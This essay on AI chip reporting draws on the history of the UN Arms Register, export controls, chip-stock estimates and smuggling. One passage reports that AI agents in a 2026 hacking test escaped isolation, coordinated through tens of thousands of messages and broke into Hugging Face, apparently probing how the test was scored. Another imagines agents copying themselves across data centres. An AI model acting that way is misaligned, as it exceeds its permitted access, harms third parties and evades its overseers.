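These cases suggest five conditions under which a shock leads governments to agree on reporting. The conditions are testable only if an observer can check them before knowing the outcome.

For states to agree to report something, their governments must blame it for the harm that occurred. An official declaration naming it as a cause, like the G7's in July 1991, is evidence that they do. Experts from rival states must also have already agreed on a proposal, at least in outline. The sponsors must include major suppliers, or more generally the states with the most to report. The first step must demand little of governments, so that they can comply using records they already keep, without admitting inspectors or giving up sales. Finally, rival powers must not block the agreement. One way to assess this is to check whether any opponent has a veto in the body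 that will decide.

The table applies the conditions to the four cases. Some of the entries are close calls.

| Condition | Iran-Iraq War | Chernobyl | Iraq's nuclear programme | Invasion of Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm blamed on the thing to be reported | Only for chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text ready | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Major suppliers among the sponsors | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, the United States late |
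| Cheap first step | No, suppliers were selling to countries at war | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rival powers did not block it | Never tested | Yes | Yes, after long talks | Yes |
| Result | No register | Treaty in five months | Protocol in six years | Register in sixteen months |

How easily one government can block an agreement depends heavily on where governments negotiate. China did not vote for the Register, but it could not block it, because no member has a veto in the General Assembly. The experts who review the Register, however, work by consensus. Chalmers and Greene describe how the 1997 review group came close to small but useful changes, such as lowering the threshold for artillery from 100 mm to 75 mm and for warships from 750 tonnes to 400. The details were ready and the changes would have required little of governments, but Egypt stopped them by refusing to agree unless the Register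 also covered weapons of mass destruction. The group also had no recent shock to hurry it.

The St Germain Convention of 1919 gives some support to the idea that agreement depended on the main suppliers taking part. It followed a much greater shock, the First World War, but still failed without the United States. However, it required export licences as well as publicity, and that added burden may have mattered as much as the US absence.

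The table's four cases are only weak evidence for the five conditions, which can be met or unmet in 32 combinations. The Register and the Chernobyl convention met all or nearly all of the conditions, so these successes do not reveal which were necessary. Several conditions were unmet in the case of the Iran-Iraq War, and it is unclear which of them prevented a register. The conditions were also drawn partly from the history of the Register, so the Register is bound to satisfy them. Two of the cases arose from the same war, and the three agreements all date from 1986 to 1997, when relations between the major powers were unusually good. Good relations alone might account for much of what the table attributes to five separate conditions.

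Governments agreed on the Additional Protocol six years after the Register, even though the protocol lacked a ready text and an easy first step. Those two conditions may affect how quickly governments agree more than whether they agree. The list of five conditions would be weaker if a shock met all of them and no agreement followed, or if governments reached a reporting agreement that rival powers had tried to block in a body where they held a veto.

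## What governments can see today of AI chip sales and stocks

By 1990 anyone who read SIPRI's yearbooks could learn roughly what weapons Iraq had bought. In late 2026 nobody publishes a comparable record of the AI chips in each country. The US government receives detailed reports on some of its exporters' sales, and a few other governments have begun to ask data-centre operators for figures, but they keep most of this information private. Researchers estimate the rest, mainly from company accounts.

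### The chips and their buyers

AI chips carry out many simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the work of training large AI models and running them for users. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, and Huawei of China design most of the rest. Designers generally leave manufacturing to others. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced American designs, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuit patterns on silicon. SMIC of China makes chips for Huawei. TSMC also came under investigation for making some of Huawei's chips, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

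A single chip gives little advantage, so developers link tens of thousands of them to work on one model. If the work divides evenly, 100,000 chips finish in nine days what 10,000 would finish in ninety. A developer with more chips can train a bigger model in the same time or try ten ideas instead of one. After training, the number of chips limits how many people or automated agents can use the model at once. Better methods can make up for some of the difference, so the number of chips is only a rough guide to what a developer can build.

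Many developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, rent most of their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to *AI Chip Owners* by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company, so an inventory built the same way would list almost no chips under OpenAI.

Chips also differ so much in speed that counting them requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's H100, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The US government uses "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

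Neither a count of chips nor a total in H100-equivalents suits every purpose. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within earlier US limits, and Chinese buyers probably bought about 1.5 million before April 2025. That is only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 at running a finished model. The Register avoids this difficulty by counting every tank as one, however old.

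### What exporters must tell Washington

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, licenses exports of advanced chips. Until January 2026 it refused licences for China by default. It now reviews applications case by case for chips below a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the company's Blackwell chips, and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits.

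The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out what a company must disclose when it applies for a license to export a chip model to China. The company must give the number of units of that model it has shipped to customers in the United States, and show that its exports of the model to China will provide no more than half the computing power it has sold to those customers. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list anyone who will rent the chips remotely from China, Russia or six other places. Before export, samples from every shipment are tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory.

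In the same week, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when a company imports them for a customer outside the country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Since the testing takes place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan should pass through American customs twice on their way to China. Washington would then have a record of their arrival and departure, in addition to the licence.

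The public does not routinely see these records. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce must give licence information to certain congressional leaders on request, and two Democrats made such a request in December 2025, according to the Office of Gregory Meeks (2025). On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the act to publish the figures for China. Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips, and Commerce had approved about 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by IFP, another Washington think tank, had estimated that the January rule could permit one million.

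The figures were broken down by buyer. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD through a subsidiary. Alibaba had approval for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Mast called the figures the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the 2018 act, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports.

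But approved chips are not always delivered. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. A reader who treated the published list as a record of China's purchases would have overestimated them by hundreds of thousands of chips. The Register has the opposite weakness because it omits orders.

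BIS had objected to this kind of reading before, when the same committee disclosed 301 licences for suppliers to Huawei and SMIC in October 2021, worth almost $103 billion. BIS replied that such an "arbitrary snapshot" could not show how well its policy worked, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. Commerce added that exporters use only about half of their licences, according to a Reuters report republished by Up News Info as *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. The objection is fair, though Commerce could have addressed it by publishing shipment data too.

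BIS closed one large gap in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting computing power on restricted chips in data centres outside China, which involved no export to China. Under an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already providing that much had 90 days to obtain a licence.

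The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must report to BIS every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the reports include the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports are more detailed than the Register's yearly form, but they go only to BIS and cover only the exempt shipments to these five countries.

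BIS also withdrew a January 2025 rule, which it never enforced, that would have limited the chips installed in dozens of middle-tier countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that the caps applied to a country's cumulative computing power, so BIS would have had to keep a running total for India, Poland, Israel and others. Those totals would have covered only foreign countries, but they would have been closer to a record of holdings than anything now in force.

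### Finding a chip after its sale

A licence shows where an exporter intends to send a chip. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require exporters to be able to check where it went. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed several methods, including inspections or inventories at the approved site, and certificates from an American company that operates the chips itself. Another method is for a trusted server in a known place to send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delay.

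Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Pressure grew in the autumn over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US agents had investigated for suspected smuggling. The New York Times reported that American officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the allegation unfounded, and Megaspeed says it takes its legal obligations seriously.

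Senators attached the Chip Security Act and two related measures to the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The January version of the AI Overwatch Act, one of the related measures, would have required the administration to notify Congress before AI chips went to China (Axios, *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to keep all three measures in the final package, but neither chamber had yet passed it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Bloomberg).

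Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run Nvidia software that can locate processors for US government audits. If the bill passes, the US government will learn much more about chips abroad, but it would not have to share the data with the countries where the chips are or publish a total.

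### What other governments ask

Malaysia is planning the most direct disclosure requirement for data-centre operators. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that the law would require them to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, they import. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the requirement would cover only chips under US export controls, and the government expected to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027. An analyst told the newspaper that operators had never had to disclose such information and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators only rent out buildings and power, and may not know who uses the machines.

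On 12 November the Malaysian minister said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later sent them abroad, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Six days later he said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in breach of US rules, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports. Both statements can be true, because not every re-export breaks American law, but his ministry could not yet tell legal re-exports from illegal ones.

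Under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, operators of data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts report their energy use, water use and other indicators every year. They do not report the number or model of their AI chips, and nobody can reliably work these out from electricity use, because chips draw different amounts of power and stand idle part of the time.

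The United States briefly came closer to a national inventory. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. BIS proposed regular reporting in September 2024, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before BIS had completed the rule. China's industry ministry publishes a total for the country's computing power but does not break it down by chip and owner. No government is known to publish a count of the AI chips on its territory.

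### Estimates from company accounts

Listed companies must publish their revenue and investment, but not how many AI chips they sell or buy. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and sometimes the share from its largest customers. It has said it shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and three million Blackwells up to October 2025. Microsoft, Google and Meta publish their total investment, but not how much of it they spend on chips.

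Epoch AI estimates chip sales by splitting Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI products among the chip models, then dividing each model's share by an estimated price. If a model brings in $30 billion, Nvidia has sold a million chips at $30,000 each, or 1.2 million at $25,000. Since the real price is uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and publishes the middle result with a range that contains 90 per cent of the others. It uses analysts' estimates and the companies' investment figures to divide the chips among owners.

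Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much power as New York City uses. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so a year-old count would be far too low.

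The table covers Nvidia's largest customers. Omdia, a market research firm, counted the chips each bought in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated each company's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

| Company | Nvidia chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | about 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | about 9% |
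| Google | 169,000 | about 9% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 7–8% |

Google and Amazon also own large numbers of chips they designed themselves. Even purchases from Nvidia are uncertain. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 50% more than Omdia's figure, and it never confirmed how many it bought. If figures differ this much for an American company that announced its plans, outsiders must know far less about a buyer that discloses nothing.

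Epoch AI publishes corrections to its estimates. In April 2026 it found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, according to its changelog. If Oracle had reported its chip holdings, the error would have been clear at once.

The figures also have gaps that better calculations cannot fill. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies, but a significant share of the total belongs to unidentified "Other" owners. It does not track which country the chips are in, and a separate Epoch AI project that locates large data centres so far covers only a minority of the world's chips. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips, often to a server maker, so they may not be running in a data centre until months later. Since September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimated how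 much computing power five leading developers use, whoever owns it. But nobody outside the companies can check who is using a given chip on a given day, or for what.

### Chips that nobody declares

Estimates are weakest for China, where some chips arrive illegally. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought over 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. The range is narrow because researchers can work from sellers' published revenue.

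Smugglers don't report their sales, so estimates of smuggled chips are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and investigative reporting, which pointed to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimated 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power and more than ChinaTalk's estimate of legal foreign purchases, while the low end would be well below ChinaTalk's figure. In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of China's capacity for training models, with a median of 10 per cent.

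Indictments cover only the smuggling that investigators found, so more enforcement may raise the number of known cases even if smuggling falls. Huawei chips made in China add to the uncertainty because foreign customs services cannot track domestic production. Nobody publishes figures for chips held by the Chinese armed forces, or for chips that owners have resold privately, put into storage or scrapped.

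### Proposals for an international record

The most detailed recent proposals come from researchers. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI systems more capable than humans, published a draft international agreement. It would require governments to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where an international body would monitor them. The agreement goes far beyond the Register because it aims to limit what owners do with the chips. No government is known to have adopted it.

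Governments have accepted some voluntary reporting on AI, but it does not cover chip sales or stocks. Since 2025, companies have sent reports to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. The reports describe how each company manages the risks of its AI systems.

No government is known to report its AI chip holdings to any international body, and the Register has no category for them. Reports under the two 2026 US rules go to BIS, and location data under the Chip Security Act would go to Commerce. Malaysian operators would report to their own ministries. The EU's database covers energy.

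If Malaysia passes its law, its operators will declare imports of chips whose exporters already report to Washington or apply there for licences. Officials in the two countries could then compare their figures for a shipment, which may be the closest governments come to cross-checking. Johari said in November that the American authorities could always ask his government for confirmation, but he did not propose to publish the numbers.

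## Whether a shock could bring states to report AI chips

Judging by the conditions drawn from the Register and three other crises, a shock could lead governments to report their AI chips, but most of the shocks people now worry about would probably lead them to regulate something else. Even after the right kind of shock, the 1991 agreement to report only transfers would suit chips much less well than it suited tanks.

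The kind of shock matters because governments act on what they blame. A state might build up its stock of chips and then attack a neighbour, or suddenly gain a military advantage that others attribute to its computing power. Either would resemble the Iraqi case. If instead an AI system caused a serious accident, or someone used one in an attack, investigators would ask who built the model, how the developer had tested it and why the safeguards had failed. In 2026 governments faced an attack by AI agents and a scandal over smuggled chips, and their responses can be compared.

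### What governments did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. During the test the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

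The agents ran on chips, but a complete inventory of OpenAI's chips would not have warned anyone of the attack. The obvious questions were about testing and supervision, and American policy that autumn dealt with those.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by their boards. The controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, which fits the July attack closely. But the law firm attributes the accord to general concern about AI safety, and in June Trump had already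 ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release.

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, signed the accord, but the accord's promises concern models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies are to hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the published milestones concerns hardware. In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around 1 February 2027. The report's subject is broad enough to include chips.

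The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI on 25 and 26 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Washington promised the next exchange "by November", as Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also reported. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, does not mention chips.

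A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel is more like the convention on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl than the Register, because governments would report only after something went wrong.

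Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. These reports describe no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place in another form.

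Governments did act on chips in November, but in response to suspected smuggling at Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Nvidia's chief executive stepped down over his relationship with the suspected Chinese agent tied to Megaspeed. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips and on exports to five countries. In the same week as Bessent's speech, Malaysia announced its plan to make data centres declare their chip imports.

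The scandal may only have hastened the American rule, which National Law Review calls "long-awaited". Still, the year's events fit the idea that governments act on what they blame. They asked for promises about models after an attack by AI agents, and tightened control of chips after suspected smuggling. But the November measures gave information to Washington, not to other governments, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the scandal had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. The scandal therefore drew attention to hardware but made the two main powers less willing to share information about it.

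### Which shocks would lead governments to blame chips

The closest parallel to Iraq would be a middle-sized power that bought several hundred thousand chips from American companies and used them to run a war against its neighbour. Supplier governments would face the questions that British ministers faced in 1991. They would already hold many of the sales records and could publish them without the buyer's cooperation, as exporters did with their sales to Saudi Arabia in 1993. Washington and Beijing could also agree to report sales to such a country without disclosing how many chips they had at home.

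Blaming the chips would still be harder than blaming Iraq's tanks. The tanks were visible in Kuwait, but the chips would stay in a data centre while drones or missiles did the damage. Outsiders would have to show that the number of chips had made a difference, when the cause might have been a better algorithm or a stolen model. Some of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies that did not want to publish it.

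Many people in Washington already tend to see chips as decisive. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security at Anthropic, testified to the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up in AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this view. But if this view is widely shared when a crisis comes, a declaration like the G7's of July 1991 would be easy to draft.

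Chip stocks are concentrated in the United States and China, so the aggressor might be one of them. Reporting would then depend on the country that the others blamed. In 1991 governments did not need Iraq to report its arms purchases, because its suppliers could. No foreign supplier could report the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei. If one power gained a military advantage without a war, it would have little reason to reveal the computing power behind it. Its weaker rivals might also prefer to hide how far behind they were, for the reason Chalmers and Greene gave for weak states' secrecy.

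An accident could lead governments to report chips if missing information about them had made it worse. Suppose a group of agents copied itself onto rented computers in several countries, and officials took days to find out which data centres to contact. They would blame the lack of a record as well as the developer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects that fatal AI mistakes in warfare will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", as VOA quotes him. What people reconsider would depend on the error, and few accidents would draw attention to hardware as directly as the hypothetical one above.

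### Drafts, suppliers and rivals

In 1991, a group that included American, Soviet and British experts agreed on a proposal before the General Assembly voted. No comparable agreed proposal exists for AI chips, although researchers have drafted plenty of text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require at least 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, whether within a country or across a border. For international transfers, both governments would work with the treaty's technical body on the route, custody and receipt. Broken or surplus chips would be treated as working chips until that body had arranged for their destruction to be certified.

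These clauses address the Register's late reports and its neglect of deliveries within a country. But they belong to a treaty meant to stop the development of superintelligence, so a government that wanted only information could not easily sign it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a lighter scheme, which would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and have producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a registry. Random audits and location checks would follow in later phases. The scheme initially aims to preserve the leverage of the United States and its allies over the most advanced hardware. Buyers would have good reason to see this as a suppliers' club, which importing countries also feared in 1991.

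The 1991 resolution may be the best available model for reporting AI chips, because it does not limit what anyone buys. A drafter could copy its yearly request, its matching reports from exporter and importer, and its review after two years.

The best reason to think a chip register could work is that only a few companies design and make advanced chips. Washington already uses this concentration to control supply. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, factories anywhere in the world need an American licence to hand over certain advanced chips they make or package, unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Designers based in Taiwan can qualify as authorised, but those in Israel cannot. A government with this much control over the factories could obtain figures on most of the world's supply.

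The same concentration makes American support essential. In 1991 Britain, France, Germany and the Soviet Union could sponsor a register while Washington hesitated, because they sold many weapons. No group of middle-sized exporters could sponsor a chip register without the United States. At the Shenzhen summit Trump told leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety (CNA). A request for data is not regulation in the usual sense, and a president could present it as a check on China. But Washington already receives much of the data in private and would need some advantage from sharing it.

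A modest first step would add little to exporters' work. American suppliers must already file monthly reports on some shipments, and the proposal for a chip registry describes them as fully capable of tracking transfers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), many data-centre operators may also have to find out who their customers' customers are to meet the November rule's licensing deadline of 17 February 2027. Records should therefore improve even without an international agreement.

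China could decline to take part, and the export controls give it a strong reason to. When a government reported importing tanks in 1992, the purchase was usually legal and the seller had approved it. If China reported all the Nvidia chips on its territory, the figure might exceed what American companies had legally sold it, and American prosecutors could use the difference as evidence. For a similar reason, South Africa, then under an arms embargo, would not report its exports. A register of chips would be much easier to agree on if the United States and China first settled which sales were legal, or at least promised not to use the reports for enforcement.

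### Why chips are harder to report than tanks

Governments own nearly all tanks, while companies own most AI chips. A government can report its army's purchases by asking the defence ministry, but it needs legal powers to question a cloud company. Hurd admitted in 1991 that Britain lacked such powers over its arms exporters. Malaysia is in a similar position today. Its trade ministry had no details of the data centres' customers in China when the American rule took effect (The Straits Times).

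American law can make exporters ask foreign data centres about their customers. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a data centre that declines to describe its customers raises a "red flag", which the supplier must resolve before the sale. This works only while the data centre wants more American chips, and the information goes to the supplier and perhaps to the US government, not to the country where the chips are.

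Companies also often keep the number of chips they have secret, because it shows competitors how large an AI model they could train and how many customers they could serve. In 1992, by contrast, the United States, Britain and France published the quantities of weapons they had sold but withheld the models. A national total would hide individual companies' numbers in the United States, which has many large chip owners, but would hide much less in a country with two or three big data centres.

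Most AI chips are used for civilian work, but the same processor can recommend videos or help design a weapon. The US Commerce Department exempted data-centre services used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products or social-media posts. The exemption ends if the system generates text, images, audio, video or software. American officials therefore had to classify chips by use. The Register's founders avoided this problem by listing finished weapons and leaving out dual-use goods, but everything in a chip register would be dual-use. A large national total might reflect only commercial uses such as advertising.

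Checking how chips are used would be far harder than counting them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a simple log in which an operator records which projects its chips work on. The paper rates this as weak evidence because an operator could probably falsify the log, for example by splitting one large training job to look like several small ones.

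Tanks stay in service for decades, but chips lose their importance within a few years. Trump told Fox News that American companies might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced (CNA). Rapid growth also makes late reports less accurate. If a country acquires 1 million chips in one year, 3 million in the next and 9 million in the third, and all stay in use, it has 13 million at the end of the third year. If purchases triple again, it acquires another 9 million in the first four months of the fourth year. A return filed at the end of April would list 13 million chips when the country had 22 million. By the end of September, around the time of year when the UN published its first returns in 1993, the reported figure would be less than two-fifths of the real one.

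A chip can also serve someone on another continent without moving. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor for China's Alibaba. A register of transfers would have shown the chips arriving in Malaysia, but not their use for Alibaba. Unlike the Hungarian tanks in the Register's 1996 returns, which could defend only Hungary, chips in a Johor data centre can be rented to developers in a different country every week.

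### Who would be exposed if only transfers counted

The chip trade also makes it harder to define a transfer. In a hypothetical year, an American company has 1,000 chips made in Taiwan. It sells 600 to American cloud companies for use in the United States, 200 to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia, 100 to a Malaysian company that rents them to a Chinese developer, and 100 to a German university. Meanwhile, a Chinese factory makes 300 chips for Chinese developers. The table compares two ways of counting transfers with the number of chips each country's companies and universities use.

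| Country | Chips that arrive from abroad | Chips that its buyers acquire from a foreign company | Chips that its companies and universities use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 600 | 0 | 800 |
| Malaysia | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Germany | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The middle count is the closer of the two to the Register's rule that title and control must pass to a recipient in another state. It treats the Taiwanese factory as a contractor of the American designer, and it treats a cloud company's chips abroad like tanks that a government sends to its own troops abroad. Under this count the United States is not on the list, but if a chip counts whenever it enters a country, the United States is the largest importer. Neither count includes China, although its developers use 400 chips.

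Washington would probably prefer to count sales between companies, and Beijing to count arrivals. Other countries would notice that counting sales exposes Malaysia and Germany while hiding the two countries with the most chips. This is a stronger form of the complaint importers made in 1991. Counting transfers did little harm in the Gulf, the region that worried governments most at the time, but counting chip transfers would reveal least about the countries that worry them most today.

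The gap between China's reported imports and its stock of chips would probably widen. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build up its own industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times). If the industry catches up, China's reported imports will fall as its stock grows. Smuggling adds to the problem, because an American exporter and Malaysia could file matching reports for chips that are later shipped to China, just as Austria and Jordan could have done for the howitzers bound for Iraq.

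Taiwan makes most AI chips but has had no seat at the UN since 1971, and the Secretary-General did not ask it to report to the Register in 1993. This mattered little for weapons, since Taiwan was mainly a buyer and its suppliers could report the sales. But China stopped reporting for about a decade from the late 1990s in protest at American entries for sales to Taiwan. A chip register that followed UN practice would have no report from the place where most of the trade begins, and China might not report if Taiwan were included.

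Importers could report the chips they received from Taiwan, or the United States could report on behalf of its chip designers. Either way, the manufacturer's government would not independently check the figures. Reporting could also start outside the UN, in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which held the November summit in Shenzhen. APEC calls its members economies rather than states, and Taiwan belongs to it as "Chinese Taipei", alongside China, the United States, Japan and South Korea. All the countries on the November rule's new licensing list except Brazil are also members. APEC works by consensus and cannot bind its members, but reporting to the Register is voluntary too. However, APEC leaves out Europe, India and the Gulf states, and China might resist a scheme that gave Taiwan a larger role.

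A useful register of chips would have to request production figures on the same terms as import figures, as Egypt wanted for weapons. In 1991 the Assembly merely invited states to add figures on production and holdings, which would be inadequate for chips because production and domestic sales account for most of what matters. Reporting production would be easier for chips in one respect, since a few factories make the advanced ones and each already counts its output. The United States would also reveal less than it might fear, because researchers already use American companies' accounts to estimate their purchases. China would reveal much more and would want something in return, probably on export controls.

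### What governments could draft before a crisis

Liao told VOA that governments should do their homework "before paying a terrible price". He meant studying how AI errors could start or worsen a war, but the Register's history supports the same advice on reporting, since the study ordered in 1988 gave the Assembly something detailed to adopt in 1991. A majority in the Assembly could order a study of chip reporting without American or Chinese votes, although the study would be much less useful without experts from both countries. The chip-registry proposal would start with technical working groups of officials and company specialists, which the US–China dialogue could set up without committing either side to a register.

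The experts' hardest task would be to define a transfer. Under the November rule, Commerce treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain. An international text could borrow this idea and apply it neutrally, so that renting a large share of a data centre to any foreign company would count as an entry. The law firm also warns that operators may find it hard to measure how much computing power each restricted customer can reach, so drafters should test the definition with a few cloud companies before proposing it to governments.

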